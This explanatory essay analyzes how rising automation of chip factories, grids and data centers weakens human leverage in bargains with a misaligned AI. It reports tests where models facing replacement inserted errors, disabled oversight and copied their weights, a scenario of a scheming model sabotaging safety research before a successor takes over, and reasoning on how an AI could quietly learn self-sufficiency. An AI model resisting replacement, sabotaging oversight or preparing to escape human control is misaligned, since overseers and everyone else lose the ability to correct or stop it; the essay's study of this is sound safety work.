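# How falling AI dependence on human labor affects the stability of human–AI settlements

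## What is a settlement between humans and a misaligned AI, and why does human labor matter to it?

A settlement between humans and an AI is any arrangement, written or tacit, under which the two sides divide resources or rights and do not fight. The idea comes from a small, recent literature in which lawyers, philosophers and AI safety researchers use the theory of why states go to war to analyze AI systems whose goals differ from people's. Much of the argument depends on AI's need for human labor. People still make the chips, run the power stations and replace the parts that fail, so an AI that fought humanity and won would lose that work.

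### Misaligned AI and the reasons to bargain with it

An AI is misaligned when it acts on goals that conflict with those of the people who built it or live with it. It need not be malicious or conscious. Engineers train modern AI systems by rewarding behavior that looks right, rather than writing goals in directly, so a system can learn a different goal that earns the same reward. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) retell the well-known case of a program that researchers trained to race a boat in a video game, with points for hitting balloons along the course. The program learned to spin in a small lagoon and hit the same balloons repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

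An AI that steers a boat in circles harms nobody, but a much more capable system with a goal equally far from the intended one is dangerous, because nearly any goal is easier to reach with more computers and energy, and a system can't reach any goal once its owner has switched it off. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, point to tests in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. The models slipped errors into their answers, tried to disable oversight and copied what they treated as their own weights to other servers.

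Developers' two standard defenses are training an AI to have the right goals (alignment) and monitoring and restricting an AI they do not trust (control). Bargaining is for cases in which both have partly failed. Transformer's 2026 article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* quotes Salib on the reason to bargain: "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one." An AI that could attempt a takeover, but could not be sure of success, might prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble on getting everything.

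That reasoning applies only within a certain range of AI power. People can simply turn off a weak system. At the other extreme, Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* compares the situation to humans stepping on ant-hills, where the stronger party loses so little from the conflict that models of strategy no longer apply. The range between may be wide, and its upper limit depends a good deal on how much the AI still needs from people.

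It is unclear whether current AI systems want anything that a person could pay them. Transformer describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic. They gave Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, the chance to object to tasks it did not want to do, and in some versions added a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choosing. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But offering money changed its behavior no more than offering to let it raise its objection with Fish directly. The model responded to a cooperative option, but there is no sign that the payment was the reason.

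### A limited deal with an early, weak AI

The more modest kind of settlement is a one-off deal with an AI that has little chance of taking over. Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris proposed it in 2025 in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*. A schemer here is a misaligned AI that hides its aims and behaves strategically. Their scenario begins in March 2028 at a company whose latest model has automated software engineering. The model wants power but knows it cannot get it, so it mostly does its job and sabotages safety research where this is hard to spot. Nobody finds out, and in December the company deploys a stronger successor, also misaligned, which eventually takes over.

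The deal is meant to buy the weaker model's help before that happens. The company would donate money earmarked for that AI to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The money could pay for computing time for the AI to work out what it values, or go to a cause the AI favors. Most of it would stay in escrow until people had tools good enough to check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. In return, the AI would demonstrate its own misalignment, stop the sabotage, report the security holes it knows of, and reveal any secret signals its copies use to collude.

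The main reason for an early misaligned AI to accept a settlement is that its alternatives are bad. The proposal counts an AI as "early" if it has no more than about a 1% chance of coming through the period of rapid AI progress with significant control over the future. A successor will soon make it obsolete. It could help that successor take over, but it would gain only if the successor shared its goals or chose to reward it afterwards. Goals that arise by accident in training may not arise the same way twice. The two models also cannot agree on terms in advance, because the successor does not exist yet, whereas humans can make an offer now. And if the company failed to align the early model, it is hard to see how that model could align its own successor in secret and with less feedback.

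The weak point is trust, on both sides. AIs are not legal persons and cannot sue for payment. Researchers also routinely place models in simulated situations without telling them, which gives a model reason to treat any offer as another test. Salib adds in the Transformer article that developers may modify or shelve an AI that confesses, which would exclude it from any cooperation that follows. Redwood Research has partial answers, such as promising compensation for the confession itself and spending visibly on endowments and legal arrangements beforehand. It does not claim that the scheme works for strong AIs. An AI that wants a lot of resources and has a fair chance of winning would probably ignore the offer or hold out for substantial control over the future.

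### A standing arrangement of rights

Salib and Goldstein are concerned with those stronger systems. Under present law an AI is property, and a company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goal has every reason to shut it down or retrain it. The AI has every reason to prevent that. They model the standoff as a game with illustrative payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
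| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a legal promise not to delete AIs does little to help, because whatever the AI gains from it, humans lose, and the AI will expect them to withdraw it once it becomes expensive. Nor can the two sides rely on a contract not to destroy one another, because after a breach there might be no court left to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations do, so that the two sides can trade. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. No single trade matters much, but trades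 can go on indefinitely, whereas an attack happens once. If each side gains 3 per trade, 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 from a successful attack.

Salib and Goldstein note that the numbers are only schematic. They leave out discounting and suggest that including it would generally just raise the number of trades required. This seems too optimistic. If each side values the next trade at a fraction δ of the present one, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of trades is enough. A small chance each round that trading will stop for good has the same effect as a lower δ, so the peace depends on both sides expecting the trade to last.

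Humans own land, minerals and computers that an AI might want. Selling these could keep the peace, but only until they have all been sold. After that, humans would mainly have their labor left to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that if this labor loses its value to AIs, private law rights will not keep humans safe.

They think human labor could keep its value for a long time, even if AIs become better than people at everything. Their example is an AI that cares only about finding prime numbers. It could steer robots around its data center and maintain the servers more efficiently than any technician. But steering robots would use chip time that it could spend on primes, so it may do better to hire a person to maintain the servers and pay them with something that takes little chip time to produce. Economists call this comparative advantage. The argument holds as long as the AI's scarce resource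 is chips, which people do not need to live. If the AI is short of energy instead, it would do better to maintain the servers itself, because people use energy too and the AI would get more maintenance out of the same amount.

### The bargaining model of war

Both proposals assume that fighting does enough damage to make a bargain worthwhile. Fearon (1995) gave that assumption its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, which asks why states ever fight when they know beforehand that war will destroy part of what they are fighting over. Suppose two parties dispute $100, and either can start a fight. Each has an even chance of winning, and fighting costs each of them $20. Fighting is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both would do better under any of the many splits that give each more than $30.

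The same reasoning carries over to humans and an AI. Let everything in dispute add up to 1. Write w for the AI's chance of winning a conflict, and c_A and c_H for the cost of conflict to the AI and to humans, meaning what each side loses by fighting even if it wins. A side's disagreement payoff is what it ends up with if the two reach no bargain. In this model that means war, so the AI's disagreement payoff is w − c_A and the humans' is 1 − w − c_H. The AI will accept any share of at least w − c_A. Humans will concede any share up to w + c_H, because beyond that point they would do better to fight. The divisions between these limits, which both sides prefer to fighting, form the bargaining range:

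w − c_A ≤ the AI's share ≤ w + c_H

Suppose an AI has a 0.8 probability of winning a war against humans (w = 0.8), and fighting would destroy value worth 0.5 to the AI and 0.15 to humans. War is then worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.30 to the AI and 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05 to humans, so both do better under any division that gives the AI between 0.30 and 0.95. The width of that range, 0.65, is the sum of the two losses. A stronger AI moves the range up without changing its width, as long as neither end passes 0 or 1, so strength alone does not give an AI a motive to fight.

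The AI may have a motive to demand nearly everything, though. Humans in this example could end up with 0.70 or 0.05, and the model does not determine which, so a stable settlement can still be very bad for them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) makes the general point that bargaining secures for humans what they would get from disagreement, which may be far less than they had before the AI existed.

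The cost of 0.5 is also somewhat doubtful. Fearon measures costs relative to the stakes, so the same physical loss can be a large or small cost depending on what the winner hopes to gain. Ten years of broken supply chains would be ruinous for an AI that wants a modest amount of computing time over the next decade, but would matter little to one that cares about the next million years. Any figure for c_A is therefore partly a guess about the AI's goals, which we know very little about.

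In their survey *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) list the simplifications that models of this kind usually make: there are two unified players, the prize is perfectly divisible, nobody misperceives anything, and war is a single lottery that ends the game. Humanity is plainly not a unified player. Even where the assumptions hold, a bargaining range means only that a bargain exists. Fearon gives three reasons why rational parties might fail to reach it: they may hide their strength or their willingness to fight, they may be unable to trust each other to keep the terms, or the prize may be indivisible. Redwood Research finds all three problems in dealings with AIs, but considers true indivisibility rare and regards trust as the main obstacle. Goldstein gives more weight than Redwood does to uncertainty about strength, because nobody knows how to convert an AI's benchmark score into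 its chance of winning a war.

In the model, the two kinds of settlement depend on different variables. The early deal depends mostly on a low w. If the AI has a 1% chance of winning, its disagreement payoff is close to zero whatever fighting would cost it, so a modest payment is enough. In a standing arrangement with a strong AI, where w is 0.8, the AI will accept a modest share only if c_A is large.

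The AI's cost of war, c_A, has several parts. A war would deprive the AI of human labor, damage its machines, and leave it exposed to rivals, including other AIs. Only the labor part falls directly with automation. It covers what the AI would lose if people stopped making chips, running power stations, and replacing failed servers. Today that would be most of what keeps an AI running. Each robot or automated factory that can do some of this work slightly reduces c_A, even if nobody breaks an agreement or makes a threat. The question is then whether the settlement survives if the labor part shrinks towards zero.

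## What work do people still do to keep AI running?

The labor part of c_A is only as large as the work people still do for AI. Machines already do much of the work from quartz mines to data centers, but no stage runs for long without staff.

### Self-sufficient AI

An AI that would lose nothing if people stopped working would have to run all of these stages itself. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, proposed a definition of such a "self-sufficient" AI in January 2026. It is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At the least, it would have to maintain its power supply and buildings. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and power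 stations. Over longer periods, it would need substitutes for materials that ran out and protection against hazards such as geomagnetic storms.

The definition requires deployment as well as ability. An AI that could run a power station does not qualify if people still run all the power stations, because the robots it would need are not in place. Cotra regards this as a strength of the definition, since she expects companies to automate the supply chain soon after machines become capable of it. It also suits the analysis of settlements, because an AI's losses in a war would depend on the machines that exist when the war starts.

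An AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output that it could still produce without humans, and θ is 0 today. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that at any time so far, removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would have cut its output by 100%. A modern farm produces far more than a medieval one, but its tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle if nobody worked there. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines alone can first produce anything, however slowly. For AI production, this is the point at which θ rises above 0. An AI could be self-sufficient with θ far below 1, because it would only have to survive and grow, and could do both slowly.

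Cotra's 100% is a long-run figure. A solar farm keeps producing electricity for months or years with nobody there, so θ is higher on the first day without people than after a year.

### How many people does AI need?

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. She gave the figure in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. She said she did not know the real number, and Lee did not dispute her guess.

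Cotra and Lee disagree about how few people AI could need. Cotra can imagine millions of robots doing the physical work, with only a few thousand people to handle what the robots cannot. Lee thinks the remaining tasks are too scattered for that. If an AI needs something from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine for the 1% of the job that a machine can't do. The number of sites then sets a minimum number of people, even if machines do nearly all the work. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the most advanced chips, has more than 5,000 suppliers, according to the blogger dnhkng in *The Silicon Leash*. If each supplier needed 20 people to cover its shifts (an invented figure), that one type of machine would require more than 100,000 people.

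Nobody seems to have properly counted the people who keep AI running. Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain, step by step, and to track how many people could die without affecting the AIs. The closest attempt is Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, an online atlas from 2026. It shows 109 stages of AI's physical supply chain in 15 countries, with 213 links between them and 394 mines, factories and offices. At 32 of the stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the supply. The atlas tracks materials, equipment and suppliers, but has no figures for workers. Studies of labor each cover only part of the chain. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has used job postings to estimate American demand for people who develop AI systems. CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge* covers the skilled trades that the United States needs for its AI data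 centers.

Part of the difficulty is deciding whom to count. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, pointed out that it is hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. A copper miner, for example, supplies kitchens and cars as well as data centers. Lee could not say whether even a heavily automated AI economy would need millions or hundreds of millions of people, and Cotra's figure is not very precise either.

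### Mines, materials and chip-making machines

Some of the raw materials for AI hardware come from unexpected places. High-purity quartz comes from Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. For years, steel mills in Ukraine were a main source of the neon used in chip-making lasers. Globaia traces an insulating film inside Nvidia's processors to sugarcane from Brazil. AI therefore depends a little on farm workers and the people who repair their machinery.

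Large open-pit mines already use driverless trucks, but mechanics service them, and crews still do much of the drilling, blasting and repair. Lee's other examples are logging, climbing poles to replace fiber-optic cable, and working through crawl spaces to connect it. These jobs are hard to automate because the surroundings differ from site to site. There is also less reason to build a special machine for a job that only a few people do in each place. Cotra accepts this and expects general-purpose robots to do such work eventually.

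Building chip-making machines still takes many people. ASML has more than 40,000 employees, besides those of its suppliers, yet it sells only a few dozen EUV machines a year. Such low volumes make it hard to recover the cost of an automated production line, and give a robot few examples to learn from. Four other companies make most of the remaining equipment in a chip factory. When one of their machines breaks down, its manufacturer often has to send a technician, so these companies' staff also help run chip factories.

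### Chip factories

Inside a chip factory, or fab, machines do nearly all the carrying. Full automation of material handling has spread since the industry moved to wafers 300 millimeters across (Hirabara, 2026, *New Standards Initiatives Kicks Off in Japan TC Chapters*). TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, still has more than 80,000 employees, many of whom are needed because the machines require constant attention.

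Much of the attention that chipmaking machines need is preventive maintenance: cleaning, inspecting and replacing parts before they fail. Companies still rely heavily on manual work and operators' experience for this, according to a white paper by SEMI, the chip equipment industry's association, and two Korean bodies (summarized in The Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry*). Procedures differ between equipment makers, and workers record many tasks by hand. Most plants also pack and move spare parts manually. In the summer of 2025 the associations asked 79 representatives of companies including Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix how long it would take to automate this maintenance. About half said ten years, and the average answer was 8.23 years, or late 2033.

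A speaker's summary in the program of SEMICON Korea, a trade fair, describes maintenance automation as still confined to isolated pilot projects. The industry blames this more on a lack of common standards than on a lack of technology. Each machine has its own layout, so a robot that can reach the parts of one may not fit into the next. A sufficiently adaptable robot could work on unstandardized machines, as a technician does. The respondents' estimate of 8.23 years may therefore be too long if general-purpose robots improve quickly, since the respondents were mostly thinking about robots they could buy.

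A labor dispute at Samsung gave a rough idea of what a modern fab can do with few staff. On the night of April 23, 2026, many workers went to a protest and then skipped the overnight shift at the company's South Korean plants. Output of memory chips fell by 18%, and output of foundry chips, which Samsung makes to other companies' designs, fell by 58%, according to union figures in Reuters' *Samsung Chip Output Plunges Overnight on Workers' Strike* (2026). The union had a reason to make the effect look large. But the test was mild, since the shift lasted only eight hours, some people still came to work, and a factory can put off maintenance for one night. Foundry output may have fallen more because foundry lines make a greater variety of products, which would require more decisions by staff.

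The union then announced an 18-day strike from May 21. The market research firm TrendForce (2026) reported that analysts expected automation and safety rules to limit the damage and quarterly revenue to barely change. Fortune (2026) quotes a JPMorgan analyst who put the lost revenue at more than 4 trillion won, or about 0.2 trillion a day. Samsung's expected operating profit for 2026 was around 300 trillion won, or about 0.8 trillion a day, so the analyst must have assumed that most production would continue.

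Both forecasts assume that the factory is still partly staffed. Samsung had a court injunction to keep essential workers on the job, and Financial News (2026) reported that it was slowing some lines before the strike because a sudden stop can spoil wafers and damage equipment. A wafer passes through hundreds of steps over several months, according to SemiMedia's *Samsung Electronics launches emergency semiconductor production plan ahead of union strike* (2026), so an uncontrolled stop could ruin months of unfinished work. Financial News reported that returning the lines to normal would have taken much longer than the strike itself. Samsung and the union reached an agreement in May.

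### Plans and results for factories without staff

Samsung wants to run its chip factories with no staff by 2030. The plan, which Saleem (2026) describes in *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage*, relies on a platform that shares live production data with outside companies and feeds it to an AI system that runs the factory. About 60 partners, mainly equipment suppliers, had joined by June 2026. Suppliers can use the data to diagnose a faulty machine remotely, without sending a technician.

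The robots are at an earlier stage. At Nvidia's developer conference in March 2026, Samsung showed a video of its planned factory (The Asia Business Daily, 2026, *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids*). In the video, a wheeled robot brings parts to a machine that has given a warning, and a humanoid robot takes the parts and inspects the machine. By November, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were reportedly working together on charging standards for mobile robots in fabs (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*). Rivals rarely cooperate on equipment, so the three companies probably plan to buy many of these robots. But they were still discussing chargers about four years before Samsung's target date.

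Results so far are more modest. Samsung says its system for detecting and diagnosing faults has cut the time needed to restore production to about a third. ServerNews reports in *«Машины, которые делают машины»* (2026) that Nvidia and Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer, have trained robots to fit critical components in Nvidia's GB300 server racks, making key stages of assembly more efficient. In both cases machines have improved factories that still have people in them, and none of the three companies has shown a plant that can run without people.

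Other industries have for many years had "dark" or "lights-out" factories, where machines work unattended. Since the early 2000s, the Japanese robot maker Fanuc has run lines that can build robots for up to 30 days without supervision. *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?* (Singh, 2026) associates the current generation of such plants with AI, detailed factory simulations and maintenance that begins before anything breaks. But a factory that runs alone for a month still needs people at the end of it and deliveries from other factories throughout. Self-sufficiency would require every plant in the supply chain, and the transport between them, to run without people.

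### Power stations and grids

An American nuclear plant typically employs 500 to 800 people, while many solar farms have no permanent staff and rely on visiting technicians. Automatic controls adjust power stations' output within seconds as demand changes, but people still schedule the stations, arrange the fuel, inspect equipment, and repair lines after storms.

Power stations also depend on factories for spare parts. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers whether they could keep running in a disaster that cut them off from modern supply chains. Most kinds need key pieces of equipment replaced regularly, and there is little historical precedent for running one without replacements. The author calls the review "very shallow", but there does not seem to be a deeper one.

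Expanding AI infrastructure takes more labor than maintaining it. CSIS now lists skilled labor as a fourth constraint on American AI, after advanced chips, capital and electric power. An AI that lost its human workforce would therefore become unable to expand before it lost all of its existing computers, and if it aimed to grow, being unable to expand might be the greater loss.

### Data centers

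A data center needs few people for its size, and most of their work is manual: replacing failed parts, plugging in cables and checking the cooling. According to WIRED reporting summarized in TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), Meta is testing robots from Watney Robotics, Kinova and ABB that swap network cables, restart servers, push loose hardware back into place and cut power to equipment. Meta already routinely uses simpler machines: a self-driving tug that moves heavy server racks and a wheeled robot that tracks inventory.

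Meta has also tried using its inventory robot for inspections, but the robot's camera can't tell a red indicator light from a green one, according to tbreak, so people still have to do some of the checks. The repair robots need human supervision and, according to Techstrong IT, struggle with speed, battery life and the clutter of a real data center. One worker feared that robots could replace 80% of the work, according to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*, but that figure is not a measurement.

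Microsoft researchers have worked on automating one of the fiddlier tasks, replacing a transceiver, the small plug-in part that connects a server to a fiber-optic cable. Other cables often hang in front of the socket. In real-world trials, one robot arm moved the cables aside while a second inserted the transceiver, and together they could complete the whole job. This is a research result on a single task, but technicians do that task very often.

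Designers can also avoid repairs altogether. In 2018, Microsoft's Project Natick sank a sealed data center off Orkney in Scotland and left it there for two years, out of technicians' reach. Six of its 855 servers failed, compared with 8 of 135 in a group on land, a failure rate about one-eighth as high. Microsoft attributed the difference largely to the nitrogen inside, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and to the absence of people who might knock the components. It later ended the project. Data centers in orbit would be out of technicians' reach permanently, since astronauts could hardly maintain them. *Robots, Not Astronauts, Will Have to Fix Space Data Centers* (Tomaswick, 2026) reports on work by the physicist Slava Turyshev on the maintenance such stations would need. If companies build them, they will have a commercial reason to develop computers that don't need human technicians.

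### What would stop first?

Suppose that all human labor stopped tomorrow, everywhere, and that nobody interfered with the machines. The table gives a rough order of failure.

| Time without labor | What stops | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to days | Most of the grid, then data centers that rely on it | Nobody supplies fuel or restarts stations after a fault |
| Weeks to months | Cooling, and a growing share of servers, where there is still power | Nobody replaces pumps, filters, cables and failed parts |
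| About five to seven years | Most of the remaining AI chips | No factory makes new ones |

Supply and demand on a power grid must match at every moment. Automatic controls can absorb small disturbances, but after a larger one people have to reroute power and restart the stations that have shut down. Gas-fired stations mostly burn fuel as it arrives. Coal stations keep a few weeks' supply, but workers have to move it. A nuclear reactor can run for more than a year between refuelings, but its safety systems would shut it down if the grid around it failed, and it would stay off without workers to restart it. Without workers, most large grids would probably fail within days, though nobody has tested this and calm weather might let them last much longer. Data centers have backup batteries that last minutes and usually enough diesel for a day or two.

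A data center with its own solar panels and batteries could survive the failure of the grid, and the panels last 25 years or more. Its next problem would be broken hardware, and published failure rates vary widely. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on 16,384 processors, it recorded 148 interruptions from faulty processors and 72 from their memory in 54 days. At that rate, about 9% of the processors would fail each year, and about 62% would still work after five years without repairs. Natick's servers failed at about 0.3% a year, a rate that would leave 98% working after five years.

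Neither figure is a good guide to an abandoned AI data center. Some of Meta's faulty processors probably went back into service, so 9% may be too high. Natick's servers ran much cooler than a modern AI rack does, and the sea carried off their heat. Both rates also apply only while the cooling works. A failed pump can shut down a whole hall. There seem to be no published figures on how long a large liquid-cooled site can run with nobody there, so the middle row of the table is the least certain.

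Chips wear out even with power and cooling. AI Impacts, a research group, says a graphics processor lasts about five to seven years. It concludes that an AI that killed everyone today would also be destroying itself.

The usual objection is that an AI would not have to save its whole infrastructure. One chip, a solar panel and a couple of robots might be enough. The robots could scavenge more chips and panels, build more robots from spare parts, and eventually make new chips with slower and simpler equipment than today's fabs use. Companies use complicated supply chains because they are cheap at scale, but an AI with no competitors could accept a much less efficient process. This is hard to rule out for a very capable AI. But robots assembled from scrap by other robots might get less precise with each generation, and the first few could break before they had built any others. In a real conflict,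 living people would also obstruct the rebuilding. Even an AI that survived this way would have given up nearly all of its output for years, so it would still lose a great deal from the conflict.

### Could an AI restart the chip factories?

Five to seven years is a long time for a capable AI, and the fabs would still be standing. Lee's main argument in his debate with Cotra is about whether the AI could get them working again. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry has disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because much of what the staff knew was never in the textbooks. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as the settings that keep a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

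AI Impacts similarly says that engineers pass on much of this knowledge through apprenticeship and that other organizations have found it difficult to copy. Better robots would not be enough to supply it, since most people already have hands that could do the work and still can't run a fab.

Cotra's first reply was that AI systems would have learned the unwritten knowledge by then, because companies would have trained them on it. Lee doubted that this would be very profitable. He suspected that machines already do most of the routine work in fabs and that people are there to deal with breakdowns. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more fabs. Chip companies cannot keep up with demand from AI, and Collier added that a shortage of trained people is holding back new plants in the United States.

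The evidence from the fabs supports Cotra's view of the incentive and Lee's view of the current situation. A model cannot learn from unrecorded maintenance, and workers still note down much of it by hand or keep it in their heads. But Samsung's data platform is partly meant to collect this kind of information from dozens of suppliers. If it works, the know-how will gradually move from people into a system that an AI can read.

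Her second reply is that an AI may not need the knowledge in advance. A sufficiently intelligent system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. But if a wafer takes months to go through the factory, an AI that relied on finished chips for feedback could run only a few rounds of experiments a year. Engineers get faster feedback by testing single steps, and an AI could do the same on many machines at once. That might bring Lee's decades down to years, but no one knows whether the old chips would last that long.

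A cautious AI would want to practice the work that keeps it running before it had to rely on its own skill. AI Impacts argues that people would notice this, since an AI that makes chips or runs its own grid is much easier to detect than one that lies about its goals. The argument is weaker if the practice is part of the AI's job. Samsung plans to have an AI system run its factories by 2030, and nobody there would be suspicious of the system for learning how.

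## How much leverage does that work give humans?

If all human labor stopped, AI would stop too, some of it within days. People therefore have leverage over AI, since they can make it worse off by withholding their work. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni calculates how much an AI would concede to avoid that loss. In his model, until machines do most of the work, people could in principle keep enough to be as well off as they were before AI. It is less clear that they would, because the workers AI depends on may undercut each other or be so few that an AI could buy them off or threaten them.

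### The most an AI would concede

Mohseni starts with an AI that does not care about people at all and gives them something only when it benefits. The two sides divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. Humans get a share x and the AI gets the rest.

The AI is fully productive only if humans get at least x̄, the share that sustains human labor and institutions. Below x̄, the AI's resources yield only a fraction θ of what they would with human help. An AI that took everything would produce θ of its full output, while one that left humans a share x of at least x̄ would produce 1 − x. It gains from cooperating only if 1 − x is greater than θ, so it will never concede a share of 1 − θ or more.

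Humans want to be better off than they were before AI. The share of resources that would leave them exactly as well off is x_h. It is less than the whole because AI makes the resources humans hold more productive. Mohseni measures human welfare as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the human share and s is that productivity. Before AI, s was 1 and humans held everything, so x was also 1. A share of 1/s now gives the same welfare, so x_h = 1/s.

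An exchange can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if some share is big enough for humans and small enough for the AI:

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

If AI makes human resources five times as productive (s = 5), humans need a fifth of all resources, and exchange can provide that until θ reaches 0.8. If s is 20, they need only a twentieth, and exchange can provide that until θ reaches 0.95. Both limits assume that the share needed to sustain the workforce is no larger than the share humans need (x̄ ≤ x_h). If sustaining the workforce took 10% of all resources, the limit in the second case would be 0.9.

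A value of 20 for s may be too optimistic. AI might make a computer or a laboratory twenty times as useful to its owner, but people will still eat about as much as they do now. Mohseni accepts that technology reduces only up to a point the land, food and energy people need. If the two sides compete mainly for land and energy, s could stay low however capable the AI is.

At θ = 1, human labor adds nothing, and an AI that doesn't care about people loses on every unit it leaves them. Humans' only leverage is then the damage they could do. Mohseni uses γ for the fraction of its full output that the AI would lose to human resistance if bargaining failed. This potential loss raises the limit on what the AI will concede from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + γ. At θ = 1, humans can be as well off as before only if x_h is below γ.

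The result fits the bargaining model of war. In Mohseni's model, the AI gets all the resources if bargaining fails, which is equivalent to w = 1. Its cost of conflict, c_A, is then 1 − θ from labor plus γ from damage. The table shows how large γ must be, when x̄ is small, for the AI to accept a share that leaves humans better off than they were before AI.

| Independence, θ | s = 3 (humans need 33%) | s = 5 (humans need 20%) | s = 20 (humans need 5%) |
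|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No damage needed | No damage needed | No damage needed |
| 0.7 | Over 0.03 | No damage needed | No damage needed |
| 0.9 | Over 0.23 | Over 0.10 | No damage needed |
| 1 | Over 0.33 | Over 0.20 | Over 0.05 |

A peace that rests on γ alone is a different kind of relationship, because the AI would be better off if humans did not exist.

### Why capability drops out

The first condition depends on θ but not on the AI's capability, which is surprising in a model of an AI far stronger than people. An AI with θ = 0.6 that produces 10 units with human help produces 6 without it, so it can give up almost 40% of its resources and still be better off than it would be without human help. An AI a hundred times as capable produces 1,000 units with help and 600 without, so it can also give up almost 40%. Human help is worth a hundred times as much to the more capable AI, but each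 resource it gives up would also have produced a hundred times as much.

Without robots, a highly capable AI therefore depends on people as much as a less capable one does. Capability matters indirectly, because a more capable AI could design the robots that raise θ. Mohseni assumes this link and does not derive it. He recommends monitoring how much AI still needs from people as well as how capable it is.

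He also assumes that γ falls as capability grows. If humans can destroy 10 units of output, an AI producing 50 would lose 20% of its output, but one producing 1,000 would lose only 1%. This holds for damage of a fixed size, but cutting off half of an AI's electricity would reduce its output by roughly half at any level of capability. Whether γ falls therefore depends on whether humans can still cut the AI's power as it grows more capable.

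### What the AI would actually agree to

The exchange condition limits how much humans can get from a deal. How much they get within that limit depends on the two sides' bargaining power, which in the model includes patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give humans only what they could get without a deal or what is needed to sustain the workforce, whichever is greater.

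People can do badly even when the AI depends on them completely. For example, when θ is 0 and s is 3, humans need a third of all resources. If they would lose half of their pre-AI welfare when bargaining fails, and the AI has 85% of the bargaining power, they get about 24% under Mohseni's equations. The AI would have conceded far more, but humans had too much to lose by holding out.

Mohseni also tried 16,384 combinations of values. The exchange condition held in 62% of them, but the agreement left humans better off than before AI in only 37%. These percentages reflect the ranges he chose and are not probabilities. He also followed one illustrative path along which the AI's independence, its bargaining power, and the harm it could do to humans all rise together. Humans could have stayed above their pre-AI level until θ reached 0.67, according to the exchange condition, but they fell below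 it at about 0.34.

A breakdown would probably hurt humans more as they come to rely more on AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes organizations that keep the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off, but have no workable alternative to it. If hospitals, banks and freight companies all run on AI and workers generally refused to maintain it, their customers would be hurt as well. Withholding electricity has the same drawback, because data centers often share a grid with homes. Organizations can reduce the problem by keeping trained staff and testing backup procedures, though both cost money even when nothing goes wrong.

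### Who can withhold the work?

So far, this section has treated humans as a single bargaining party. Mohseni shows what happens when they bargain separately. Suppose two or more identical groups could each supply everything the AI needs. Each names its price, and the AI picks the lowest. If one group asks for more than it would get without a deal, another can win the work by asking for slightly less, so the price falls until the suppliers gain nothing from the exchange. This happens however much the AI depends on the work. Suppliers can profit from that dependence only if they can withhold the work together.

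AI agents already hire people for physical errands, on a small scale, through a website called RentAHuman. One advertisement offered $30 an hour for counting pigeons in Washington, according to Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*. The site had about 11,000 advertisements, and Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human* reports that more than 518,000 people had signed up by mid-February 2026, or about 47 for each advertisement. Many were probably just curious, but with that many people available, no single worker can hold out for much more than the going rate. The rate is tolerable because people can earn a living in other jobs, and it could fall a long way if AI took those jobs too.

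Samsung's chip workers did much better by acting together. Their union threatened an 18-day strike by some 48,000 members and won the chip division bonuses worth about 10.5% of operating profit (Shim and Yang, *Samsung strike averted but bonuses of $416,000 for some stoke concern*, 2026). The union had asked for 15%. A memory chip worker with a salary of 80 million won could expect a bonus of about 626 million won, or nearly eight years' pay. South Korea's prime minister had warned that a strike could cause up to 100 trillion won in damage if Samsung had to discard unfinished wafers, according to Quartz (2026), although the union disputed the government's figures.

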